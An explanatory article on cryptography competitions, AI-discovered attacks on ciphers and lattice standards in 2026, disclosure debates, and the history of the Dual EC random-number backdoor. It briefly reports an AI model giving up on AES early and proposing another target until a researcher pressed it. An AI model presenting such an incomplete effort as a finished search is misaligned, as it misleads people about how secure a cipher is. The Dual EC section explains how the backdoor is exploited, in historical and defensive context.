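The post-quantum project had many more entrants, and they were more varied. *Risks of lattice KEMs* (NTRU Prime Risk-Management Team, 2021) warned that people might one day ask how NIST had standardized a key-exchange system that was later broken. Its first section is headed "Cryptanalytic overload". The team had an interest in the argument because it was promoting its own entry as the least risky of its kind, but the twelve late breaks suggest that the concern was reasonable. AI systems that find attacks may now be easing that overload.

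### Why rewarding speed can favor weaker designs

Using fewer rounds or a shorter key usually makes a cipher faster but easier to break. RSA, an older public-key system, is faster with 512-bit keys than with 2,048-bit keys, so a competition judged only on speed would choose the 512-bit version, even though attackers can break it. Competitions therefore set a minimum security level, but organizers can enforce it only against known attacks.

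Bernstein extends his model to show the effect. He divides the designs into a faster half and a slower half, with separate probabilities p₁(M) and p₂(M) that somebody publishes a break within M months. The competition now takes the fastest design that is unbroken at month 36. It will choose a slow one only if all F of the fast entrants have fallen, which happens with probability p₁(36)^F. If half of the fast designs fall in that time and ten entered, that probability is about one in a thousand. The winner is then almost certainly a fast design, and it is breakable with probability close to

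(p₁(∞) − p₁(36)) / (1 − p₁(36)).

This rule is riskier than picking at random if fast designs are more likely than slow ones to be broken late. That is still an open question. Bernstein can easily imagine why they would be, and MD5 fits the pattern, but he also accepts that the data might show the opposite.

A faster cipher can also improve security, because data may be left unencrypted when encryption is too slow. From 2015, Google required Android phones to encrypt their storage but exempted those on which AES was too slow. Many cheap phones therefore went without encryption until 2019, when Google introduced a faster method based on a version of ChaCha, another of Bernstein's ciphers.

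A fast design also leaves room for extra rounds. Bernstein estimates that Serpent needs 12 rounds, or about 75 bit operations per bit of message, to reach a security level of 2^128 against current attacks, while Salsa20 needs only 8 rounds and 54 operations. A user willing to run 80 operations per bit could use 12 rounds of either cipher, but with Salsa20 four of those rounds would be spare. Bernstein admits that the comparison is unfair, because Salsa20 came later and benefited from lessons learned from Serpent. He also says that in practice designers are overconfident and rarely offer users the large margins that a fast cipher makes possible.

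### The case for competitions

Competitions get rid of many bad designs quickly. Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, reported in December 1998 that the AES candidate Magenta was broken during the question session at the first AES conference. When attendees at the second conference were asked which ciphers should go forward, LOKI97 and Frog each got 86 no votes and one yes vote. In *Crypto horror stories*, Bernstein and Lange (2020) count 8 of the 69 post-quantum designs as attacked by the end of 2017, some of them within days. By the end of the first round, 21 designs had been broken.

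Removing those 21 broken designs cut the share now known to be breakable from 48% to 25%. Part of that drop is automatic, because removing broken designs always lowers the failure rate among the rest. But outside a competition, nobody has to remove them. The eSTREAM competition dropped the cipher F-FCSR soon after it was broken, whereas people kept using the hash function MD5, and the Flame malware was exploiting it six years after the first public collisions.

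The shortlists in the later phases also ease the shortage of analysts. Analysts have a reason to work on finalists, because an attack on one is likely to get attention and may change the outcome. Bernstein suggests that having many analysts work on one topic at once may produce breakthroughs but may also lead them to duplicate each other's work.

The results of competitions have often been good. In the 43 months after CAESAR selected its six final ciphers, nothing went publicly wrong with any of them. Bernstein criticizes competitions, but says he can think of many more failures among algorithms chosen without them. This is an expert's impression. Nobody seems to have calculated the failure rate for each group, and Bernstein found no study that measured whether competitions reduce the risk. His impression still deserves some weight because competitions strongly encourage people to publish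 attacks.

### What a security margin protects against

A security margin is meant to keep a design secure if attacks later improve. Nechvatal and colleagues report that during the AES competition, NIST compared the full number of rounds in a cipher with the number that analysts had attacked.

| Finalist | Rounds attacked | Full number of rounds | NIST's view of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 5 to 11 | 16 in the core | High |
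| RC6 | 12 to 15 | 20 | Adequate |
| Rijndael, 128-bit key | 6 or 7 | 10 | Adequate |
| Serpent | 6 to 9 | 32 | High |
| Twofish | 6 | 16 | High |

These figures look more exact than they are. MARS has extra mixing rounds around its core, and its result depends on whether the attack must also get through them. The attack on seven rounds of Rijndael needs the encryptions of nearly every possible block, which no attacker could collect.

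The comparison also puts ciphers that are easy to study at a disadvantage. A simple design attracts more analysts, who break more rounds, while an unfamiliar one may keep a large margin because analysts don't know how to attack it. Preneel and colleagues add that margins shrink as analysis continues. A large margin is therefore stronger evidence of security when many good analysts have worked on the cipher. NIST acknowledged in its final report that determining the finalists' security level was "largely guesswork", as it is for any unbroken system.

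Some people asked NIST to add rounds, for example by requiring twice as many as the best attack could break. NIST declined because the speed measurements would have to be repeated, people didn't agree on which ciphers to change or by how much, and for some ciphers it was unclear how to define a version with more rounds. Bernstein thinks such a rule would prevent most breaks, but not all. He suspects that academic cryptographers have an incentive to oppose it, since it would leave them with fewer broken ciphers to write papers about.

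Margins work best when attacks improve gradually, as they have for lattices. In *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on the cr.yp.to blog, Bernstein recalls a 2010 proposal that used lattices of dimension 256 and claimed that breaking them would take about 2^150 operations. Many papers each made the attack a little more efficient, though none refuted the claim alone, and the designers of a later system based on that proposal chose much larger lattices. Two more speedups appeared in October and December 2025. A paper in February 2026 reported saving a few more bits against ML-KEM, the lattice-based key-exchange standard that NIST developed from the competition winner Kyber.

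A security margin is useful only if it is larger than the uncertainty about existing attacks. Kyber's designers estimated that breaking its smallest version would take 2^151 operations, compared with the 2^143 that NIST required. They said the estimate could be wrong by a factor of up to 2^16 in either direction, far more than the margin of 2^8.

A sudden break can make the margin irrelevant. SIKE's largest version had a nominal security level of 2^256, but the attack on it took seconds, so making SIKE somewhat larger would not have helped.

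Margins also don't protect against attacks on the software that runs a cipher. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, so looking up a table entry is quicker if the entry is already there. In the first round of AES, each table position depends on one byte of the message and one byte of the key, so the time an encryption takes can reveal something about the key. An attacker who measures enough encryptions can recover the whole key. NIST wrote in its final report on AES that table lookups were "not vulnerable to timing attacks". Its evaluators were thinking of programs whose steps depend on the data, and a table lookup is always the same step. A few researchers had suggested attacks that use the cache before NIST made its choice.

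Bernstein (2005), in *Successful remote AES key extraction*, announced that he had recovered a complete AES key from a server by timing its responses from another computer. His attack needed about 190 million measurements. Bonneau and Mironov (2006), in *Cache-Collision Timing Attacks Against AES*, used a different method that needed about 8,000 under ideal conditions. They also found that Bernstein's attack could fail if the two machines ran slightly different background programs, and they doubted that it was practical. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2005-1797*, the developers of OpenSSL, the software Bernstein had attacked, saw no practical threat outside a laboratory. So NIST's statement was wrong, but people disagreed about how much danger users faced as a result. Bernstein maintains that timing attacks on AES still cause problems.

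Kyber had similar trouble. Its reference software went through three rounds of emergency patches for timing attacks, and most Kyber libraries had to fix the flaw known as KyberSlash. On his cr.yp.to blog, Bernstein recommends using a post-quantum system together with elliptic-curve cryptography, an older, widely used kind of public-key system, so that an attacker would have to break both. A large quantum computer could break the older layer, but until someone builds one, that layer would protect users if a mathematical break or a software bug defeated the new system. Bernstein helped design one of Kyber's rivals, so he is not a neutral critic of Kyber, but his advice would apply equally to his own design.

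## Attacks found by AI and attacks kept secret

Bernstein's estimates all rest on published attacks, so they depend on how good the public analysts are and how much of their work they publish. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new cipher has a 10% chance of being breakable, and that if it is, analysts have an 80% chance of finding the attack within five years. If they publish everything they find, five years without a published break lower the chance that the cipher is breakable to about 2%. If they publish only half of the attacks they find, the chance falls to about 6%. If they publish everything but find only one attack in five, the chance is still about 8%, and a more capable adversary may already have a working attack.

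In 2026, AI systems found attacks that expert reviewers had missed, and two AI companies kept some of them secret. Cryptographers had seen both problems before. IBM's designers kept differential cryptanalysis secret for about sixteen years, and the Flame attackers used a collision attack that was not publicly known.

### HAWK and seven-round AES

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. One was on HAWK, a signature design that had reached the third round of NIST's competition. Mathematicians had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could use it to attack the design, but nobody knew whether finding one was feasible. Mythos found one, which reduced the expected work of recovering a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

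HAWK-256 is a deliberately weak version of HAWK that the designers offered as a challenge. The versions meant for real use remain impractical to attack, but they are far weaker than the designers claimed, so the attack counts as a break. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but remove much of the reason for choosing HAWK over its rivals, and the designers withdrew the scheme.

HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review. Mythos needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing at Anthropic's prices to find the attack. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on matters such as keeping track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, and one rejected the crucial idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out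 that the attack required no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of existing tools. That fits Bernstein's suspicion that many designs survive because too few people have time to attack them.

The other attack is on a version of AES-128 with seven of its ten rounds. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack of its kind, but it needs the encryptions of 2^105 chosen messages, which nobody could ever collect. It breaks no more rounds than earlier attacks did, so AES-128 keeps its safety margin of three rounds. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) lists the best earlier attacks on five, six and seven rounds as taking roughly 2^16, 2^40 and 2^100 operations. A speedup of 800 times is less than 2^10, which is small compared with the extra work needed to attack one more round.

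Anthropic's early results on other ciphers vary widely. LEA is an internationally standardized cipher for small devices. The best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2^86 operations, but Mythos found one that takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. It also found a practical attack on 6 of Serpent's 32 rounds. For the stream cipher Salsa20 and the hash function SHA-1, it improved existing attacks by less than a factor of ten.

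### Checking an attack can take longer than finding it

Mythos found the AES attack in a week. Two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident it was correct, and Anthropic's staff spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check it and write the paper. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because anyone can generate a key for the small version and see whether the program recovers it. Nobody can run the AES attack, so people have to check it by following the argument step by step.

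AI may therefore ease the shortage of people who find attacks while worsening the shortage of people who check them. Anthropic expects this to happen in academic cryptography. Green shares the concern, and adds that models are even better at producing results that look right but aren't. Until somebody checks a claimed attack, the judges of a competition can neither fairly eliminate the design nor treat it as unbroken.

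Failed attacks by AI are also hard to interpret. In the first runs on AES, the model reported that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied block cipher in existence and suggested switching to another target. The researcher had to tell it several times to look for something difficult and worth publishing. If he had stopped after the first runs, Anthropic could truthfully have reported that its best model had attacked AES and failed. Such a report is weak evidence that a cipher is secure unless it describes how much effort went into the attack.

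### Testing many models on many ciphers

CryptanalysisBench, by Fluri and colleagues at Anthropic and several universities, gives AI models a standard set of 191 algorithms to attack, most of them losing entries from four NIST competitions. The model receives an algorithm's source code and documentation and has to write a program that attacks it. A separate program holds the secret key and answers only the queries that the rules allow. It then reruns the attack with fresh random numbers to confirm that it works. Humans therefore need to check only the attacks that take too much computation to run.

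Practical attacks were already known for 49 of the algorithms. The weakest of the five models, GLM-5.2, broke 32 of these, and the strongest, Claude Mythos 5, broke 42. A model might reproduce a published attack from its training data, so the researchers read the records of the successful runs. In many of them, the model had used a different method or found a variant of the known attack. GLM-5.2's score matters for judging what adversaries could do, because anyone can download that model and run it without its developer knowing.

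For the other 142 algorithms, the researchers could find no published practical attack. Each model broke between 6 and 12 of them at full strength. Some of these attacks exploited gaps in a specification, while others exploited flaws in the design itself. Two models independently found how to recover the full 128-bit key of SpoC, a losing entry in the lightweight competition. Mythos 5 also found an error in the published security proof of KINDI, a losing post-quantum entry. The SpoC result fits Bernstein's suggestion that some dropped designs look safe only because analysts stopped studying them.

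The models also broke between 24 and 61 weakened versions of these algorithms. That figure is less reliable, because an AI model helped create many of the weakened versions and sometimes introduced unrelated flaws, which the tested models exploited.

Green thinks AI's ability to find attacks has arrived at a good time. Organizations are already replacing their public-key algorithms, so a candidate such as HAWK can fail before anyone depends on it, but some of the replacements were already in wide use when AI systems began to attack them. Green is less worried about ciphers like AES, which were designed to be messy and hard to untangle, than about public-key systems, which need a tidy mathematical structure. Too few people have studied those structures for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

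### The lattice papers of November 2026

On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results found by an internal research version of Claude. One describes a new quantum attack on ML-KEM and on ML-DSA, its counterpart for signatures. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that ML-KEM protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites.

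Anthropic had shown the results two weeks earlier to several cryptographers, who then formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The group advises on how to disclose a break and tell the people affected. CIRG lists 21 members, including Green, and all serve in a personal capacity. One member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research, helped design both of the standards under attack. NESSIE had a similar conflict of interest during the AES competition.

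CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why the attack matters in theory but not yet in practice. The standards use structured lattices, which consist of k components of size n. For a fixed k, the attack's running time grows roughly like n^(log n), which is far slower than exponential growth. If n doubles from 256 to 512, for example, n^(log₂ n) rises from 2^64 to 2^81, while 2^n rises from 2^256 to 2^512. Scaling up the standards by increasing n would therefore add much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had expected.

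But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by increasing k, and the computation the attack needs grows very quickly with k. The attack also needs far more computation than the simple formula suggests. CIRG, which calls the new attack's scale "galactic", estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions, so the older attacks still need much less computation.

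The papers also report that Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which have less regularity for an attacker to exploit. Some of its other results strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. CIRG treats these results as meaningful evidence that the mainstream unstructured systems are secure. Failed attacks like these add to the public record, but how much they count as evidence depends on how hard Claude tried.

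Anthropic also published the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A person still has to confirm that the formal statements mean the same as those in the papers, but that is far less work than the month of checking the AES attack required.

CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will make the standards any easier to break. It still recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a much smaller quantum computer could break the older systems. It also wants NIST to standardize more designs based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient. Anthropic said its "long-term confidence" in the two standards had fallen, according to a Reuters report quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026).

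Structured lattices are popular because they allow smaller keys. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls asking in 2022 why people would not accept larger keys in exchange for a less structured problem. He never got an answer that fully made sense to him. NIST's choice of structured lattices resembles its choice of Rijndael over Serpent.

### The weaknesses nobody has described

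Two days after the lattice papers appeared, the NSA told everyone who runs or supplies US national security systems to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography. The notice, quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, refers to discoveries by AI companies that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" but does not describe them. On the same day, the NSA and two other US government offices denied that there was an "immediate and widespread threat" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

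Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal". He told people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Prince then retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines, according to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026).

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected, that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, and that the public was in no immediate danger. They did not name the affected algorithms, estimate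 the resources an attack would take or say whether it would need a quantum computer.

Outside experts have had to look for clues in the wording of the NSA's notice. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), concluded that the common 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". One of his reasons was that the NSA told operators to list where they use these curves, while still allowing RSA and a larger curve for some purposes. Hurst, in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), is less sure. The agency's earlier guidance already specified RSA and the larger curve, so he would expect them in the notice even if nobody had found a new attack.

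The newsletter writer BagheeraAltered (2026) reports in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* that from March 15, 2027, Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use P-256, one of the 256-bit curves. This fits Valsorda's reading, but Google may just be acting cautiously on the same notice. If Valsorda is right, a weakness went undetected through about four decades of public work on elliptic curves, and the elliptic-curve layer that Bernstein recommends keeping alongside a post-quantum system would give less protection than he assumed.

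### Whether to publish

The main argument for withholding the details is that people can't replace the affected cryptography quickly. Fluri and colleagues point out that a mathematical break affects every system that uses the algorithm at once, including hardware that takes years to replace. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their migrations forward by several years and still don't expect to finish before the first half of 2027. Publishing the attack now would give it to every criminal and government able to run it. Intelligence services have also been recording encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later, and nobody can protect those recordings now.

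This argument is weaker if other people are about to find the same weaknesses. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests a third group with a good enough model could too. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. They cite Shafi Goldwasser, one of the cryptographers behind the proof about undetectable backdoors, who wrote that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A short delay while people replace the most important systems therefore seems reasonable, but the longer the details are kept secret, the more likely it is that some attackers will have them while defenders do not.

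If the companies published the details, users could decide which systems to replace first, and analysts could check whether the attacks work and whether they extend to other algorithms. For now, analysts have to trust the companies and the government that the post-quantum standards don't share the weaknesses. The government includes the NSA, which breaks other people's encryption as well as protecting American systems. Its advice to stop using the vulnerable algorithms suggests that it now cares more about protection, but outsiders can't check that.

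Secrecy also leads to rumors. In the two weeks before the lattice papers appeared, people on social media falsely claimed that somebody had broken RSA, and Aaronson could not tell which of the rumors he heard were true. The main paper's title also leaked. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, posted a hash of the title so that he could later prove he had known it, and another person used AI models to guess titles until one matched the hash. Aaronson wrote that he didn't understand why Anthropic had not released the paper once the rumors started, since the attack posed no imminent threat. His objection is much weaker for the December weaknesses, because they affect systems that people use now.

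Anthropic's handling of the three cases shows how withholding attacks can distort the public record. It told HAWK's designers about their problem in June and published the attack in July, when nobody was using HAWK. It showed the lattice results to reviewers for two weeks and then released them in full, since nobody could carry out the attack. Anthropic and OpenAI have given no publication date for the December weaknesses. Each decision makes sense, but together they mean that the most dangerous attacks on the most widely used algorithms are the most likely to be missing from the record. The lack of a published attack on an obscure candidate may still mean that nobody has found one, but it is now weaker evidence for an algorithm that protects much of the internet.

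CIRG has asked AI companies to share their failures as well as their successes, including what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put into each. This would make failed attacks by AI useful as evidence without requiring anyone to publish a working attack. But a complete list of the systems that resisted would reveal, by omission, which ones had not.

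## Dual EC: how a backdoored standard worked, was approved and was withdrawn

Publishing a weakness does little good if nobody acts on it. In August 2007, two Microsoft researchers warned that Dual EC, a random-number generator in a NIST standard, could contain a backdoor. NIST did not advise against using it until September 2013, after newspapers reported that the NSA had apparently planted the backdoor. The NSA had supplied Dual EC, and NIST and two other standards bodies adopted it without a competition.

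### Why encryption needs random numbers

Software chooses keys at random so that attackers can't guess them. A computer can collect some real randomness from unpredictable physical events, but not fast enough for all the keys it needs. It therefore uses a small random value, called the seed, to start a pseudorandom number generator. This algorithm expands the seed into a long stream of random-looking numbers. Anyone who knows the seed can run the same algorithm and get the same stream.

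Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) describe in *Dual EC* how pseudorandom number generators usually work. The generator keeps a secret number, its state. For each output, it computes a new state from the old one and then computes the output from the new state. Some outputs become secret keys. Others are sent unencrypted, where an eavesdropper will see them, because the protocols that set up secure connections also need public numbers that never repeat. If these outputs reveal the state, the eavesdropper can compute every later output, including the keys, and even a perfect cipher won't protect the messages.

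### The algorithm

An elliptic curve is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy a certain equation. A rule for adding points combines two of them to give a third. Adding s copies of a point P gives the point sP, and a computer can do this quickly even if s is a 256-bit number. Finding s from P and sP is much harder, and no published method can do it on an ordinary computer for a well-chosen curve of this size.

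The Dual EC standard fixes two points, P and Q, on a curve known as P-256. Let x(P) stand for the x-coordinate of P. If the current state is s, the generator computes

s′ = x(sP) and r = x(s′Q).

The new state is s′. The generator drops the top 16 of r's 256 bits and outputs the other 240 (30 bytes). If the user needs more output, the generator repeats the calculation from s′. Larger versions work the same way on bigger curves.

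Dual EC is thousands of times slower than other generators. Its supporters said the slowness was worth it because its security relied on a well-known hard problem. An eavesdropper who sees r would have to solve that problem to find s′.

### The backdoor

The eavesdropper can avoid the hard problem by knowing a number d such that P = dQ. They first have to guess the 16 missing bits, which leaves 2^16, or 65,536, candidates for r. For each candidate, they use the curve's equation to find a matching y-coordinate. About half the candidates have none and drop out. The correct candidate gives the point R = s′Q. (Each x-coordinate belongs to two points that are mirror images of each other, but both lead to the same answer.) The eavesdropper then multiplies R by d:

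dR = d(s′Q) = s′(dQ) = s′P.

The generator's next state is the x-coordinate of s′P, so the eavesdropper has it. To identify the correct candidate, they predict the next output from each one and compare these predictions with what appears on the network. After that they can predict everything the generator produces.

Such a d always exists, because on this curve every point except zero is a multiple of every other. Calculating d from P and Q means solving the hard problem, but whoever chose the points could have avoided this by picking a secret number e, publishing Q = eP, and easily inverting e to get d. An honest designer might do the same and then throw e away, and the published points would look no different.

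Outsiders can therefore prove that the designer could know d, but not that anyone does. If the 256-bit curves are as weak as Valsorda suspects, somebody may eventually calculate d from the published points, but that would not show that the NSA had known it. The designer could have prevented this doubt by deriving Q from a public string in a way that left nobody knowing d.

### Drafting in committee

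In 1998 a committee accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) began work on X9.82, a standard for random-number generators. Dual EC entered the draft in 2003. NIST and NSA staff both worked on the document, and NIST later used essentially the same text for its own standard. Kostyuk and Landau argue in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (2022) that the NSA skillfully avoided early public scrutiny by starting at ANSI. ANSI's membership fees keep most universities out, and outsiders have to pay for its standards.

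The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was also working on random-number generators, and its 2003 draft did not include Dual EC. Of the 24 countries that voted, 19 approved the draft. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement that contained Dual EC, with the same P and Q that NIST later adopted. ISO published a standard that included Dual EC in 2005. According to the *New York Times*, the NSA called the effort to get the algorithm through ISO "a challenge in finesse" in its memos.

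NIST held a public workshop on random-number generation in July 2004. Several NSA employees took part, but Don Johnson of the security company Entrust presented Dual EC, and none of the workshop documents named its designer. That October John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who was helping to write the standard, emailed Johnson to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. That private key is the secret number e. He added that there was another way to generate Q, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote ten years later that he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

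By January 2005, Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, a Canadian cryptography company, had worked out the backdoor. They were taking part in the ANSI discussions but apparently did not report it there. Instead, Certicom applied for patents on using the backdoor, for instance to let law enforcement recover keys, and on ways to avoid it. The patent office sent the application to the Department of Defense, which recommended in February 2006 against keeping it secret. The full application appeared online in July 2006 but went almost unnoticed until December 2013. Brown later said he had been trying, "at first quietly", to make the possibility of a backdoor public.

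Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the problem to the ANSI group in 2005, according to Kelsey. The NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". It wanted existing devices that used them to be eligible for federal certification, and said it would be reasonable to let other users generate their own. NIST added an appendix explaining how to generate new points, but the standard recommended against doing so. The certification rules also required vendors to use the NSA's points in any Dual EC implementation they wanted certified.

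### The bias in the output

NIST published its draft in December 2005 and allowed six and a half weeks for comments. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, sent NIST a paper showing that Dual EC's output was biased: some patterns of bits appeared more often than by chance. Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko of Eindhoven University of Technology improved his attack in May and called the generator insecure. Gjøsteen considered the practical impact modest, but Dual EC failed the basic requirement that nobody can distinguish a generator's output from random bits.

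The bias came from dropping too few bits, so the obvious remedy was to drop more. This would also have closed the backdoor, because each extra missing bit doubles the number of candidates an eavesdropper has to try. Dropping 128 bits instead of 16 would have left 2^128 candidates. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who took part in NIST's 2014 review, wrote that the NSA had said the change was unnecessary and NIST had accepted this. He thought the NSA might have argued against the change because of the backdoor.

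NIST published the standard, Special Publication 800-90, in June 2006. It approved four generators, including Dual EC with its bias intact.

NIST changed the algorithm in March 2007 in a way that made the backdoor more useful. The standard lets software mix extra input, such as the current time, into the state before each request. In the 2006 version, the generator did this before multiplying the state by P. With such input, an eavesdropper who knew d and had seen a single 30-byte block could not compute the next state, even by guessing the input. The 2007 version updates the state once more at the end of each request, before any new input goes in. Someone who knows d can calculate that updated state and only has to guess the input.

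The official reason for the change was to protect earlier output if somebody steals the current state. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler and more efficient change would have done this without restoring the backdoor.

### The 2007 warning and what followed

Dan Shumow and Ferguson made the problem widely known in August 2007, in a short talk at the annual Crypto conference. They described the "possibility of a back door", which was all they could prove. In November the security expert Bruce Schneier recommended in *Wired* that nobody use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone had, or would ever have, the secret numbers, so it was not withdrawing the algorithm. The design gave outsiders no way to get such evidence without a leak, yet NIST treated its absence as a reason to trust the algorithm.

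NIST later counted more than 50 certified cryptographic modules that included Dual EC, which most academic cryptographers had assumed was dead. Many of the modules' users may never have switched it on. RSA Security, a major supplier of cryptographic software, had made Dual EC the default generator in BSAFE, a library that other companies built into their products. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default.

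On September 5, 2013, the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica published stories based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described a program to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence standards. The *Times* wrote that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness the Microsoft researchers had found.

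After defending Dual EC for six years, NIST reacted within days. It reopened the standard for comment and strongly recommended that people stop using Dual EC. In April 2014 it issued a draft without the algorithm. The research website *Dual EC DRBG* records that the final revision followed on June 24, 2015, nine years after the original standard.

The case against the NSA is strong but still circumstantial, because nobody has published d. The agency supplied the points, stopped Johnson from discussing a safer way to generate them, reportedly paid for the algorithm's adoption and described a program of this kind in its own documents. Felten judged it "highly likely" that Dual EC contained an NSA backdoor.

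### Testing the attack on real software

It was unclear whether the backdoor would work in practice, because an eavesdropper needs enough consecutive output to start from, and real protocols reveal only pieces of it. In a study posted in April 2014, Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and seven colleagues tested this by attacking Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects web traffic, in four software libraries that offered Dual EC. They didn't know the real d, so they replaced the points in each library with ones they had generated themselves.

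The table gives the longest time that each attack could take on the team's cluster of 16 processors.

| Library and situation | Worst-case time |
|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE, C version | 0.04 minutes |
| RSA BSAFE, Java version | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, attacker has seen an earlier connection | 63 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, attacker has seen only one connection | 183 minutes |
| OpenSSL with a bug fixed, attacker knows all the extra input | 0.02 minutes |
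| OpenSSL with a bug fixed, attacker must guess the time to the microsecond | 83 minutes |

The times vary mostly because the libraries reveal different amounts of output. When a TLS server opens a connection, it sends 28 random bytes. An attacker who sees only those has to guess 32 missing bits, which takes up to 2^32 attempts. The C version of BSAFE sends another random value from the same stream just before those bytes, so the attacker gets a complete 30-byte block and has to guess only 16 bits, which takes up to 2^16 attempts.

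OpenSSL was the only library that mixed in extra input, including the time, a counter and the running program's ID number. An attacker who knows everything except the microsecond has at most a million possibilities to try, but the attack becomes impractical if enough of the input is unpredictable.

The certified version of OpenSSL had a bug that made its self-test fail whenever a user selected Dual EC, so probably nobody had ever used Dual EC in that version. The researchers had to fix the bug before they could test the attack. The certification process had missed this obvious bug while requiring the use of the suspect points.

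Bernstein and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 processors could finish most of the attacks within a minute. The attacks also work on recorded traffic. Once an attacker has a server's state, they can read anyone's later connections to that server. If the server uses one common type of signature, the attacker can also calculate its long-term key and impersonate it. The experiment shows what an agency that knew d could do, but not whether the NSA did it.

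In 2008 an NSA employee and an outside engineer proposed Extended Random, an addition to TLS that makes each side send more random data unencrypted. It would have reduced a typical attack on Dual EC from about 2^31 operations to 2^15. The proposers said the Department of Defense wanted longer public random values for "cryptographic parity", which they did not define. Bernstein and colleagues know of no attack that the extra data would prevent. The proposal never became a standard, but BSAFE offered it as an option.

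### Juniper

Anyone who can replace Q in a product with their own point will know the matching d and can use the backdoor without knowing the NSA's secret. This apparently happened to Juniper, an American maker of networking equipment. Kostyuk and Landau report that Juniper used Dual EC, apparently at the request of the Department of Defense, in the operating system of its NetScreen devices, which companies use to encrypt traffic between their offices. According to a Bloomberg investigation they cite, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government changed the Dual EC parameters in 2012. The hackers could then decrypt Juniper customers' traffic. Juniper disclosed the problem in December 2015.

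Before this became public, Felten had warned in NIST's review that the suspected backdoor also made users less secure against criminals and foreign intelligence agencies. He therefore argued that it was not a "pure" backdoor, meaning one that only the NSA could ever exploit. The Juniper case supports his argument. The product already contained an algorithm whose security depended on a single unexplained constant, so the attackers didn't have to add a suspicious new one.

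### The NSA's side

The NSA has said little about Dual EC. The fullest account comes from a May 2014 talk by Richard "Dickie" George, the official who in 2011 defended the agency's work on DES. He had retired by the time of the talk, but was technical director of the NSA's defensive branch when NIST adopted Dual EC. He recalled saying that nobody else would use the algorithm because it was ugly and slow, but that the NSA would be able to use it. As long as the NSA's parameters stayed in the standard, he said, other people could use any parameters they liked.

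This would explain why the NSA wanted its own points in the standard, but not why it would pay RSA, as Reuters reported it did, to make other people use Dual EC. Other people also weren't really free to choose their own parameters, since the certification rules required the NSA's. Bernstein and colleagues know of no public comment from the agency on those rules, on the payment or on what it told Johnson.

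George also said he had challenged critics to generate their own parameters and recover the generator's state in real life, and that nobody had done it. The TLS study, posted a month before his talk, had done both.

### Why the review failed

In 2014 an advisory committee to NIST asked seven outside experts, known as the Committee of Visitors, to find out what had gone wrong, and each wrote a separate report. NIST's staff gave the experts a detailed and self-critical account, which Kelsey summarized the following year in a talk, *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*. He blamed NIST's reliance on the NSA, an insular editing group, the group's internal dynamics, and poor recordkeeping.

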